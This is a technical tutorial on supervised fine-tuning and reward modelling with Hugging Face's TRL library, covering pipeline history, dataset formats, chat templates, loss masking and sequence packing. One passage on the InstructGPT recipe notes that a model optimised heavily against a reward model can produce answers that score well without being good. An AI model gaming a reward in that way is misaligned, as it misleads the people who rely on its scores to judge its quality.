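# Supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling with TRL's SFTTrainer and RewardTrainer

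## What the two training stages do and when a pipeline needs them

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, by learning to predict each next token in a very large body of text. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly, so it may follow a question with another question instead of answering it as an assistant would. Post-training is all the training that follows, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reward modelling. TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), an open-source Python library from Hugging Face, provides the SFTTrainer class for SFT and the RewardTrainer class for reward modelling.

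A single prompt from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) shows how the stages differ. The task is to find the total a startup spends on software over two years if it spends $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second. One of the paper's models answered $16,000. Another calculated that the second year cost $4,000 and answered $12,000.

SFT trains the model to imitate the good answer, so it doesn't use the $16,000 answer, which is an example of what to avoid. The trainer joins the prompt x and the good answer y into one text and adjusts the model to make each token of the answer more probable given everything before it. Over many examples, it maximises the average of log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer.

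A preference pair contains both answers, with the $12,000 one labelled "chosen" and the $16,000 one labelled "rejected". A reward model learns from such pairs. It is usually a language model whose output layer gives a single number instead of a next token, and it is trained to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. It can then score new answers that no person has labelled. Reward modelling helps most with prompts such as "How do I clean my car?", where many answers are acceptable and a person can pick the better of two more easily than write the ideal one.

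### The three-stage recipe of 2022

The standard way of combining these pieces comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers used SFT to train GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because four ranked answers yield six preference pairs and nine yield 36. Finally, the researchers trained the SFT model further by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

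The reinforcement learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO changes the language model in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Leaving aside an optional term for pretraining text, the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π_SFT is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The second term penalises drift from the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added it because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model optimised heavily against it can produce answers that score well without being good.

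The later stages of this recipe therefore depend heavily on the SFT model. It wrote most of the answers that the contractors ranked. The reward model began as a copy of an SFT model with its last layer removed, PPO took the SFT model as its starting point, and the penalty measures distance from it. The reward model supplies only its scores and the initial weights of the value function, an auxiliary model that PPO uses to estimate how much reward to expect. A weak reward model thus damages only the PPO stage, while a weak SFT model damages reward modelling as well.

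Both additions helped. On OpenAI's test prompts, the contractors liked plain GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, then the SFT model, then the PPO models. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

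### How TRL came to package the first two stages

TRL is older than this recipe. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, dates the repository to 27 March 2020, when it was under the account of its first author, Leandro von Werra. The release history in *trl 1.0.0* (von Werra, 2026) begins three days later with version 0.0.1. As its name suggests, the library developed around reinforcement learning. By early 2023 it had a PPO trainer, while the earlier stages were in example scripts such as those for StackLLaMA, a worked demonstration of the whole recipe.

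That changed with version 0.4.2 on 7 June 2023, which introduced both SFTTrainer and RewardTrainer. Younes Belkada of Hugging Face was the main contributor to both, according to TRL's release notes, *QLoRA RLHF, SFT Trainer and RewardTrainer*. In the same release, Belkada also added support for models compressed to 4 bits per weight, so that larger models fit on modest hardware. The stated aim was to let users run the whole recipe with few lines of code.

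The first RewardTrainer required users to convert both answers in each pair to token IDs themselves and supply them in four columns with fixed names, according to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation for version 0.4.7 of July 2023. In version 1.11.0, the basic example for either trainer on the package page of Hugging Face's *TRL* loads a public dataset, passes the trainer a model name and starts the run. The newest release is 1.12.0, of September 2026.

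TRL added DPOTrainer, for direct preference optimization (DPO), in version 0.5.0 on 2 August 2023, exactly eight weeks after RewardTrainer appeared. In the release notes, TRL's developers described DPO as not relying on a reward model, so a pipeline that uses it can skip RewardTrainer.

Version 1.0 followed at the end of March 2026. The announcement, Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), divides the library into a stable part, which follows semantic versioning (a change that breaks users' code requires a new major version number), and an experimental part, which carries no such promise. SFT and reward modelling are in the stable part, along with DPO and two newer reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO. The trainer list in the documentation, Hugging Face's *TRL*, marks PPOTrainer as experimental and leaves RewardTrainer unmarked, which means stable. The developers promote a method based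 on how much people use it relative to the work of maintaining it, so the split is not a ranking of methods. Users can build on RewardTrainer, but its stable status does not mean that most pipelines need it.

### What open recipes have run with TRL

Zephyr is the clearest early example of a pipeline that used SFT but no separate reward model. Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face started from the base model Mistral 7B and used TRL for both training stages. They ran SFT on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then DPO on preference pairs drawn from 64,000 prompts. Each prompt had four answers from different models, scored by GPT-4. They paired the highest-scoring answer, as the chosen one, with a random one of the other three, as the rejected one. They used no human labels. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, and the team published its code as the Alignment Handbook.

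Their experiment with leaving out stages is the best evidence in these recipes for keeping SFT. They trained Mistral 7B in four ways and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions. DPO without SFT scored 4.76, SFT alone 6.64, and SFT followed by DPO 7.00. The model trained without SFT often gave a sensible answer and then kept going, printing a string of empty role markers, because it had never learned the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Replacing DPO with a second round of SFT on the best-rated answers lowered the score from 6.64 to 6.19. DPO's gain therefore came from more than seeing good answers, and the comparison with worse ones seems to have mattered.

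The size of that gain is less certain. On AlpacaEval, a second benchmark, adding DPO raised the win rate only from 85.65% to 86.07%, less than the stated error of about 1.2 points. GPT-4 also supplied both the preference scores and the grades, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 favours models trained on its output.

SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from July 2025, had a longer training pipeline. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the team first continued training on 140 billion tokens of general reasoning text. It then ran SFT for four passes over a 1.8-billion-token dataset, then a variant of DPO called anchored preference optimization (APO). For part of the preference data, the team used answers from a large Qwen3 model as chosen and answers from a very small one as rejected, so nobody had to compare them. Performance on long documents had dropped by this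 point, and the team recovered it by averaging the model's weights with an earlier checkpoint's. The pipeline used no reward model or reinforcement learning.

Hugging Face post-trained SmolLM3 with TRL, according to its *Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The company begins nearly every post-training pipeline with SFT because it consistently improves results and most base models are too unrefined to benefit from more advanced methods. The company also hoped to have an SFT baseline within a day of the end of pretraining. This speed probably explains much of why SFT is the default first step.

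These are Hugging Face's own models, so they show that TRL is adequate for serious work, but not that others chose it. Outside Hugging Face, *From Base to Reasoning Model*, by the company Pluralis, reused SmolLM3's reasoning data and chat template and ran that stage with TRL. Two popular fine-tuning projects, Unsloth and Axolotl, build on TRL's trainers and have thousands of users between them. At version 1.0, Hugging Face counted 3 million TRL downloads a month, compared with about 102,000 for veRL and 3,600 for OpenRLHF, two libraries that specialise in reinforcement learning.

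Download counts are a poor guide to use, however. An automated test that reinstalls the package every night adds to the total each time, and installing another project that depends on TRL can add to it too. The count also covers the whole library, so it doesn't show how many people have run RewardTrainer. Popularity measures can also differ widely. LLaMA-Factory, another training tool, had nearly four times as many GitHub stars as TRL but less than 1% as many downloads. Hugging Face conceded that most deployments are private and that TRL's full reach is hard to measure.

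Not all major open recipes depend on TRL. Training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) point to recipes in NVIDIA's NeMo repository for its Nemotron 3 models. A table of frameworks from UPPMAX, a Swedish academic computing centre, lists NeMo RL, OpenRLHF and Open Instruct as covering SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, as TRL does.

### Choosing a pipeline

Before choosing a pipeline, a team should ask whether it needs to train a model at all. Hugging Face's *Playbook* advises checking whether an existing open model is good enough, and whether the team has good data for the task and a way to measure success. If training makes sense, the choice of pipeline depends mainly on what kind of feedback is available.

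**SFT alone** suits a team that can get good example answers for a task with a fairly settled form, such as extracting fields from documents or writing in a house style. *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of a No Starch Press book on post-training, calls SFT the field's workhorse and often the only technique needed. SFT is also the sensible baseline for any longer pipeline. In the Zephyr experiment, SFT accounted for most of the final score.

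**SFT followed by DPO** suits a team that has preference pairs and wants the model to prefer one kind of acceptable answer to another. DPO starts from the same objective as the PPO stage, reward minus a penalty for drift. Its inventors showed that the model π* which is optimal for a given reward satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where Z depends on the prompt alone. For two answers to the same prompt, the Z terms cancel. The difference in reward then depends only on probabilities that the language model itself can supply, and no separate reward model is necessary. In the startup example, DPO raises the probability of the $12,000 answer, relative to the SFT model, by more than that of the $16,000 answer. The training needs no newly sampled answers, which makes it cheap, but it also confines the lesson to whatever pairs the dataset happens to contain.

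**SFT followed by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards** suits mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can test the result. The startup prompt is one example, since a few lines of code can compare the final figure with 12,000 without a learned reward model. The usual algorithm in TRL is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. The average replaces PPO's value function, which saves memory. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score, so the SFT model must already succeed on some attempts and fail on others.

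**SFT, a reward model and reinforcement learning** together make up the full recipe of 2022. This pipeline makes sense when quality is a matter of judgement that no program can check, and the team wants the model to improve on fresh answers of its own rather than on a fixed set of pairs. It is also the most demanding choice. PPO involves a trained model, a frozen reference, a reward model and a value function, and the reward model can be wrong. GRPO and RLOO are alternatives to PPO that need only a score for each answer, which a reward model can provide.

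The reward model's place in published recipes has shifted over time. Most of the following comes from *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026). Rejection sampling means generating several answers and keeping only the best.

| Recipe | Stages | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT, reward model, PPO | Supplies the reward for PPO |
| Llama 2 (2023) | SFT, then rounds of rejection sampling and PPO | Two, for helpfulness and for safety |
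| Zephyr (2023) | SFT, DPO | None |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO | Filters sampled answers |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | No stage of its own |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | Reasoning training, SFT, APO, weight averaging | None |

SFT appears in every row. A notable pipeline without it is DeepSeek's R1-Zero of January 2025, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero to seed reasoning behaviour for the full R1 model, whose recipe began with SFT. A pipeline can also include a reward model without using PPO. For Llama 3, Meta trained a reward model but ran no reinforcement learning against it.

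Recipes from 2026 keep SFT but make the later stages more complex. Lambert and Timbers describe a growing pattern in which a laboratory trains several specialist models, each by SFT and then reinforcement learning, then trains one general model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text the general model generates. Xiaomi introduced the pattern with MiMo Flash v2 in January, and the recipes for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra extended it to ten or more specialists. GLM-5's recipe instead follows SFT with separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general behaviour.

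None of the 2026 recipes in the survey lists a learned reward model as a separate stage, but the outlines are brief, and a round of "general" reinforcement learning could well use one. The most direct evidence of one comes from Argonne National Laboratory slides, which summarise Nemotron 3 as SFT followed by checkable rewards together with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This evidence is weak because the label doesn't specify what form the feedback took. A learned reward model in 2026 is therefore most likely to be used alongside a checker, to score qualities such as tone and helpfulness that the checker cannot test.

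## Preparing conversations and choosing which tokens are trained on

SFTTrainer turns each training example into a row of token IDs and a matching row of labels. The model takes the token IDs as input, and the labels determine which tokens it learns to predict. A mistake in either row often raises no error, so following an example through each step can help catch it.

### Four dataset formats

An example can consist of plain text or of messages, and it can be one whole sequence or a prompt with a separate completion. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* calls plain text "standard", messages "conversational" and whole sequences "language modeling". The same fact looks like this in each format:

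| | Whole sequence | Prompt and completion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | `{"text": "Half of 8,000 is 4,000."}` | `{"prompt": "Half of 8,000 is", "completion": " 4,000."}` |
| Messages | `{"messages": [{"role": "user", "content": "What is half of 8,000?"}, {"role": "assistant", "content": "4,000."}]}` | `{"prompt": [{"role": "user", "content": "What is half of 8,000?"}], "completion": [{"role": "assistant", "content": "4,000."}]}` |

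The plain-text completion starts with a space because the trainer joins the two strings unchanged. Unlike a single string, prompt-completion data also records where the answer begins. TRL's documentation covers converting prompt-completion data into whole sequences but not the reverse, so a team whose data already separates prompts from answers should keep them separate.

Datasets with other column names need a short conversion. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation (version 1.12.0) shows one for a medical dataset. The question becomes the prompt, and the written reasoning and final response together become the completion. Users can instead pass the trainer a `formatting_func` that builds the text of each example, but this turns the data into whole sequences, so by default the model also trains on the questions.

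Data for tool use needs an extra column, `tools`, which lists the functions the model may call. Each entry is a JSON schema with the function's name, purpose and arguments, and the chat template usually writes these into the system message. In Hugging Face's example, the user asks the assistant to turn on the living room lights, the assistant calls `control_light`, a message with the role "tool" gives the result, and the assistant confirms that the lights are on. The `get_json_schema` utility can generate the schema from a Python function.

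### From messages to tokens

In an example conversation, the user asks for half of 8,000 and the assistant answers "4,000." The user then asks for the sum of the two numbers, and the assistant answers "12,000."

The chat template is a short program in the Jinja templating language that combines these four messages into one text. Qwen2's template, for example, writes each message as a start-of-turn marker, the role name, a line break, the message text and an end-of-turn marker. The tokenizer normally has a single token for each marker, which keeps the markers distinct from ordinary words.

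Templates can also add text that the dataset doesn't contain. If a conversation has no system message, Qwen2's template inserts one that describes the model as a helpful assistant, according to Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*. SmolLM3's template adds a knowledge cutoff and the current date.

During generation, the template ends the prompt with the marker and role name that open the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* explains that generation runs until the model produces an end-of-sequence (EOS) token or fills its context window. For a chat model to stop when its answer is complete, it must have learned to produce the end-of-turn token at that point, and the generation software must treat that token as EOS.

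Many base models have no chat template. The `chat_template_path` setting can copy one from another model, and Hugging Face uses it to give Qwen3 0.6B Base the template from SmolLM3. According to Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities*, a related function, `clone_chat_template`, copies the template, adds any missing tokens, enlarges the model's embedding layer to fit them and sets the same EOS token in the tokenizer and the model. `chat_template_path` also accepts a Jinja file, but users must add the special tokens and resize the embedding layer themselves.

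Some base models, including Qwen's, already have a chat template, but its end-of-turn token differs from the model's EOS token. Hugging Face advises setting `eos_token` to the template's end-of-turn token, and gives Qwen2.5-1.5B as an example. If the two don't match, the model may end its turn correctly while the software checks for a different token. The model then keeps generating text, often a made-up next question from the user and an answer to it.

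The Zephyr model trained without SFT also failed to stop, in its case because it had never learned the template. Printing the output with special tokens visible helps distinguish the two faults. If the end-of-turn token appears and the text continues past it, the EOS setting is wrong. If the token never appears, the model probably didn't learn to produce it.

Padding is another possible cause. Short examples need filler tokens to match the longest one in a batch, and the loss ignores these. If the padding token is the same as the EOS token, code that masks every copy of it also masks the real EOS tokens. Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, the documentation for version 0.9.6, warned users to keep the two distinct. Version 1.12.0 uses the EOS token for padding when the tokenizer has no padding token, but its documentation describes masking by position, which should leave the real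 EOS tokens unmasked.

### From tokens to loss

At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The token-level cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually does:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(y_t | y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is everything before it, and the sum covers the N tokens included in the loss. Suppose "12,000." and its end-of-turn token make up three tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their losses are 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105, with a mean of about 0.34. The first token, which has the lowest probability, accounts for about two-thirds of the total loss and so has the most influence on the training update.

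The model's output at each token predicts the next one. For example, the loss compares the output at the last token of the prompt with the first token of the answer. The trainer makes this one-token shift itself, so labels that users supply should line up with the input tokens.

A label is normally the ID of the token at that position. The label −100 removes the position from both the sum and N, but the model still reads the token and uses it to predict later ones. TRL always gives padding this label, and a loss mask assigns it to other parts of the text. Users who tokenize their own data can supply a `labels` column that already contains the −100 values.

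Masking changes the reported loss even when the model stays the same. Suppose the example also includes two question tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 and therefore a loss of 2.303. Without a mask, the mean loss over all five tokens is 1.13, compared with 0.34 over the three answer tokens. Loss curves from runs with different masks are therefore not comparable.

### Three ways to mask a conversation

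The table shows which parts of the two-turn conversation count toward the loss under each setting. The completion-only results apply when the dataset puts everything before the final answer in the prompt.

| Part of the conversation | Full-sequence | Completion-only | Assistant-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | Loss | −100 | −100 |
| First question | Loss | −100 | −100 |
| "4,000." and end of turn | Loss | −100 | Loss |
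| Second question | Loss | −100 | −100 |
| "12,000." and end of turn | Loss | Loss | Loss |

In version 1.12.0, the default loss depends on the dataset. Whole sequences, whether text or messages, get full-sequence loss. Prompt-completion examples get completion-only loss, which users can turn off with `completion_only_loss=False`. Assistant-only loss requires messages and is off unless the user sets `assistant_only_loss=True`. By default, an ordinary chat dataset with a `messages` column therefore trains the model to write the users' questions as well as the answers, which may surprise people who assume that SFT always masks the questions.

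Users can also combine the two masks on conversational prompt-completion data. This is useful when a completion contains a tool call, the tool's result and a final answer, because the model shouldn't learn to write the result.

#### Generation markers

Completion-only loss requires only the boundary between prompt and completion. Assistant-only loss is harder because the template has already merged all the messages into one text. The template must therefore have the keywords `generation` and `endgeneration` around the part that writes the assistant's messages, so that the tokenizer can return a mask with 1 for each token from that part and 0 for the rest. In an example from Hugging Face's *Playbook*, a user's question and the assistant's reply come to 46 tokens. The first 18 get a 0 and the other 28 get a 1.

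In that example, the keywords also enclose the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which does little harm because the marker is easy to predict. TRL's version of the LFM2 template puts the marker outside the keywords, since the model never has to generate it. It is more important that the keywords enclose the end-of-turn token, because otherwise the model gets no training in when to stop.

Most models' templates lack these keywords. For common model families, TRL swaps in a patched template when a user turns on assistant-only loss. Hugging Face lists patches for Cohere, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma, GLM-4-MoE, GPT-OSS, Llama 3, Nemotron 3, Phi-3, several Qwen generations up to Qwen3.6 and a few others. TRL recognises a model by comparing its template with stored copies, so users may need to add the keywords to a customised template by hand.

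Turning on assistant-only loss for Qwen3 can change the model's input as well as the loss mask, because TRL uses a patched chat template. Qwen3's original template omits the reasoning block from some assistant messages, depending on their position in the conversation, while TRL's version always includes it. The SmolLM3 team also kept the reasoning in every turn during training.

TRL may reject `assistant_only_loss=True` for models that accept images, even when the data is text-only. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, a user found that this happened with Qwen3.5-4B-Base because TRL loaded it as a vision-language model. TRL's list of patches includes vision-language families such as Qwen3-VL, so the restriction may depend on the version. A workaround is to split the conversation into two prompt-completion examples, one for each answer. Both answers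 then contribute to the loss without any keywords, but the model processes the first exchange twice.

#### The older method

In earlier versions of TRL, `DataCollatorForCompletionOnlyLM` searched each example for a string such as "### Assistant:" and masked everything before it. The search compared token IDs, so it could fail because some tokenizers split the same string differently depending on what precedes it. In Hugging Face's example, the Llama 2 tokenizer splits the string into four tokens starting with 835 when it stands alone, but into five tokens starting with 2277 and 29937 when it follows a line break. The search then finds no match and produces the error shown in the documentation. The recommended fix was to tokenize the string with a line break in front and discard the first two tokens.

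This class also didn't work with packing, and the SFTTrainer documentation for version 1.12.0 doesn't include it. But old code is still in circulation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints an example that uses the class along with `max_seq_length`, which `SFTConfig` now calls `max_length`.

### Whether masking the prompt helps

The usual argument for masking is that the model is meant to answer questions, so training it to predict them wastes effort and may lead it to memorise prompts. A LessWrong post, *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, calls training on whole transcripts by far the most common mistake its author sees in empirical alignment research. A commenter replied that a friend had made this mistake in 2021 with a customer service model, which then made a sexual comment during a demonstration to a potential customer. The friend eventually found that a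 user had once written the comment to the model.

But the same commenter questioned whether the practice does much harm in general, since training on related text often helps. The post's author replied that the warning was mainly about research, and that they would be mildly surprised if commercial products often showed odd effects. Another commenter found masking most useful with long system prompts, which often repeat word for word across a dataset. That commenter mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and suspected that training on irrelevant tokens could use up its limited capacity.

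Benchmark experiments are less favourable to masking. The largest, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025), gave prompt tokens and answer tokens separate loss weights between 0 and 1. It tested 35 weight combinations on each pairing of five base models and three datasets, training 525 models in total, and averaged their scores from five benchmarks. Ordinary masking, which weights prompt tokens at 0 and answer tokens at 1, was not the best choice in any of the 15 pairings, and full-sequence loss was best in one. The best combination beat ordinary masking by 6.55% on average.

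This result is weaker evidence against masking than it seems. With 35 combinations to choose from, any particular one would by chance miss first place in all 15 pairings about 65% of the time. Chatterjee and colleagues also chose the best weights on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain, which inflates it. The gain was below 3% in more than half of the pairings. For Mistral 7B on the largest dataset, the best prompt weight was zero, so the 1.57% improvement came only from multiplying the whole loss by a constant. Six gains exceeded 10%, however, and are harder to dismiss.

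*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes a clearer case for training on prompts. It compares answer-only loss with loss on both instructions and answers, excluding the template's own tokens, for Llama 2 7B trained on seven datasets. With about 3,000 examples selected from the Dolly dataset, including the instructions raised the mean score on 18 language tasks from 46.58 to 48.95. On a dataset with long instructions and short answers, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 4.42% to 9.78%, though both figures are low. With the 1,030 examples of LIMA, whose answers are longer, the win rate barely changed.

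Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting. On LIMA, the model trained on instructions had a higher loss on the training answers (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on answers from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). This fits their finding that the method helps most when answers are short or examples are few, because the model then has little else to learn from. They don't propose the method as a general replacement for masking.

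A small loss weight on prompt tokens may be enough. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (*Instruction Fine-Tuning*, 2024) found that weights between 0.01 and 0.5 worked best for multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks after training on short completions, while weights near 1 were better for long answers. `SFTConfig` has no setting for fractional prompt weights, so using them in TRL requires a custom loss.

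Two reports from 2025 compare training with and without prompt masking, and their results conflict. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) describes two runs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 30,000 synthetic examples. The run with loss on the prompts scored 39.4 and the masked run 38.7. With English and French excluded, the scores were 31.8 and 29.7. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face found that masking user turns added a few points, mostly on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. IFEval is also the benchmark on which Chatterjee and colleagues found the highest average prompt weight to be best.

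Differences in data may explain some of this. In SmolLM3's baseline mixture, answers averaged about 2,150 tokens and context 266, so prompts made up only about a tenth of the text. Masking is a sensible default for data like this because it barely lowers benchmark scores and avoids teaching the model to write as the user, a problem benchmarks rarely test for. With a few thousand examples that have long prompts and short answers, it is worth trying SFT both with and without masking.

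### Checking one batch before training

All of these steps leave their results in the batch that the trainer passes to the model. Once the trainer exists, a few lines are enough to inspect the first example:

```python
batch = next(iter(trainer.get_train_dataloader()))
ids, labels = batch["input_ids"][0], batch["labels"][0]
tok = trainer.processing_class

print(tok.decode(ids))                  # everything the model reads
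print(tok.decode(ids[labels != -100]))  # only the tokens that carry loss
```

For the two-turn conversation with assistant-only loss, the second line of output should contain "4,000." and "12,000.", each followed by its end-of-turn token. If the questions also appear, the loss isn't restricted to the assistant's answers. If nothing appears, either the mask excluded the answers or truncation removed them. If an end-of-turn token is missing, the model won't learn to stop. Users shouldn't set the decoder to skip special tokens, because that would hide the end-of-turn tokens.

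The first line matters as well, because the prompt can be wrong even when the mask is correct. While building SmolLM3, Hugging Face noticed that the model ignored requests to play a character such as a pirate. A bug had removed the custom system message from every training example, and the template had inserted its default message instead. The benchmark scores looked fine and didn't change after the team fixed the bug, but reading one full example would have revealed it.

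## Setting sequence length, packing and the loss for supervised fine-tuning

If an inspected batch contains no answers, truncation is a likely cause. SFTTrainer cuts off any part of an example beyond `max_length` tokens, counting the prompt, the answer and the chat template's markers. The default in version 1.12.0 is 1,024.

### Choosing a maximum length

With the default limit of 1,024 tokens, an example with a 900-token prompt and a 400-token answer keeps only the first 124 tokens of the answer and loses the end-of-turn token. If the prompt alone exceeds 1,024 tokens, none of the answer remains, and the model learns nothing from the example under completion-only loss. Hugging Face has deprecated the "keep_end" truncation mode, which cuts tokens from the start instead, and plans to remove it in version 2.0.

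The default is short for much current data, such as SmolLM3's, whose answers averaged more than twice the limit. The best guide is the dataset's own length distribution, measured after applying the chat template:

```python
lengths = sorted(
    len(tok.apply_chat_template(ex["messages"], return_dict=False))
    for ex in dataset
)
for q in (0.50, 0.90, 0.99):
    print(q, lengths[int(q * len(lengths))])
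```

A reasonable starting point is a maximum sequence length that covers about 99% of the examples, if memory allows. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* warns that a large limit can exhaust memory and, without packing, may waste much of the computation on padding.

The few examples that are still too long can be truncated or skipped. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open reasoning model, reports skipping every example over its 65,536-token limit. Skipping avoids training on unfinished answers, but it also removes the longest examples, which may contain the hardest problems. For models that accept images, Hugging Face recommends `max_length=None`, because truncation can remove image tokens and crash the run.

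### Packing short examples into one row

A longer limit leaves more room for padding when most examples are short. Packing fills that room with other examples. TRL uses the best-fit decreasing algorithm, which sorts the examples from longest to shortest and puts each one in the row where it leaves the least free space. If no row has room, the algorithm starts a new one.

Six examples of 700, 600, 500, 400, 300 and 200 tokens pack into three rows of 1,024 tokens. No two of the three longest fit together, so each starts its own row. The 400-token example would fit with either the 600 or the 500, and it goes with the 600 because that leaves a smaller gap. The 300 then goes with the 700, and the 200 with the 500.

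| Row | Examples | Tokens used | Tokens free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 + 300 | 1,000 | 24 |
| 2 | 600 + 400 | 1,000 | 24 |
| 3 | 500 + 200 | 700 | 324 |

The rows are 88% full. Padding all six examples to 700 tokens would make the batch only 64% full.

Setting `packing=True` turns this on, and `max_length` then sets the length of the rows. The `packing_strategy` setting determines what happens to examples that don't fit in one row:

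| Strategy | A 1,500-token example with rows of 1,024 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| `"bfd"` (default) | Keeps the first 1,024 tokens and drops 476 | Loses the ends of long answers |
| `"bfd_split"` | Makes pieces of 1,024 and 476 tokens | The second piece lacks the question |
| `"wrapped"` | Joins all examples into one stream and cuts it every 1,024 tokens | Cuts short examples too |

Of the six examples above, "wrapped" would cut the 600-token and 400-token ones, although each would fit within a single row. Each row boundary cuts about one example, so the share of examples cut is roughly the average example length divided by the row length. For examples averaging 450 tokens, that is about 44% with rows of 1,024 tokens but less than 1% with rows of 65,536.

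This may explain why the method is still used in long-context training. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes joining the SFT examples for a Japanese model family and cutting them into 64K-token chunks, discarding the incomplete chunk at the end. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, packing in TRL versions up to 0.18 also cut examples at arbitrary points. Rerunning a script from those versions with `packing=True` now produces different training data.

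### Keeping packed examples apart

In row 1, the 300-token example follows an unrelated 700-token one. With ordinary causal attention, its tokens would attend to all 700. To prevent this, the trainer restarts the position numbers at zero for each example, so the row has positions 0 to 699 followed by 0 to 299. FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention, uses the restart to locate the examples at tokens 0–699 and 700–999, and computes attention separately within each. This gives the same result as a block-diagonal mask, which allows each token to attend only to earlier tokens of its own example.

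TRL turns on this padding-free mode automatically with "bfd", but the user must still load the model with FlashAttention 2 or 3:

```python
args = SFTConfig(
    max_length=4096,
    packing=True,
    model_init_kwargs={
        "attn_implementation": "kernels-community/flash-attn2"
    },
)
```

Without suitable attention code, examples can contaminate each other. The loss still falls, because the model can learn from contaminated rows as well.

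Hugging Face's *Padding-free training* warns that models with linear attention, including Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, ignore position numbers and need explicit sequence boundaries from the data collator, the code that assembles each batch. If the boundaries are missing or the right kernel package is not installed, these models treat the whole batch as one sequence without any error or warning. TRL relies on position numbers for standard models, so users should confirm that their version of TRL supplies explicit boundaries before packing data for one of these models.

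### How packing changes each optimizer step

Packing also increases the effective batch size. The six examples filled three rows, so at that ratio a batch of eight rows holds about 16 examples instead of eight, and an epoch takes half as many optimizer steps. The ratio can be larger. In *Packing Analysis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), packing reduced a fine-tuning run of Llama 3 8B on 69,000 conversations from 1,964 steps to 492.

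Fewer steps at the same learning rate may leave the model undertrained, especially on a small dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests adjusting the learning rate, but there is no reliable formula. A common rule is to raise it in proportion to the batch size. Wang and colleagues found that this rule worked with padding but not with packing, where the number of conversations per row varies. A team that turns on packing should therefore try two or three learning rates again, or reduce the number of rows per step.

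Another option is to set `padding_free=True` and leave packing off. The trainer then samples a normal batch and joins its examples into one long sequence, so the number of examples per step doesn't change. IBM Research's *Improving Hugging Face training efficiency through packing with flash attention* tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 20,000 examples from each of two datasets. Throughput doubled on FLAN, whose examples vary widely in length, and increased by a factor of 1.4 on the more uniform OrcaMath. Peak memory fell by 20% on FLAN and 6% on OrcaMath. Validation loss was identical to that of the padded runs.

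### Evidence on speed and quality

Packing speeds up training, and the gain grows with the length limit. On the Tülu 3 dataset, *Hierarchical Balance Packing* (2025) found that packing made training 2.6 times faster than random batches did at a limit of 4K tokens, 3.8 times faster at 32K and 7.3 times faster at 128K. K2-V2's developers estimated that putting one example in each row would have made more than 95% of each row padding. Best-fit packing left fewer than three padding tokens per row.

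The argument for best-fit packing over "wrapped" comes partly from pretraining. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, as summarised in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, found that joining and cutting documents harms learning, and that best-fit packing improves performance while keeping rows nearly full. That study split long documents instead of discarding their ends, so it supports "bfd_split" more directly than TRL's default. Splitting involves a different trade-off in SFT, because the second piece of a split answer is separated from its question.

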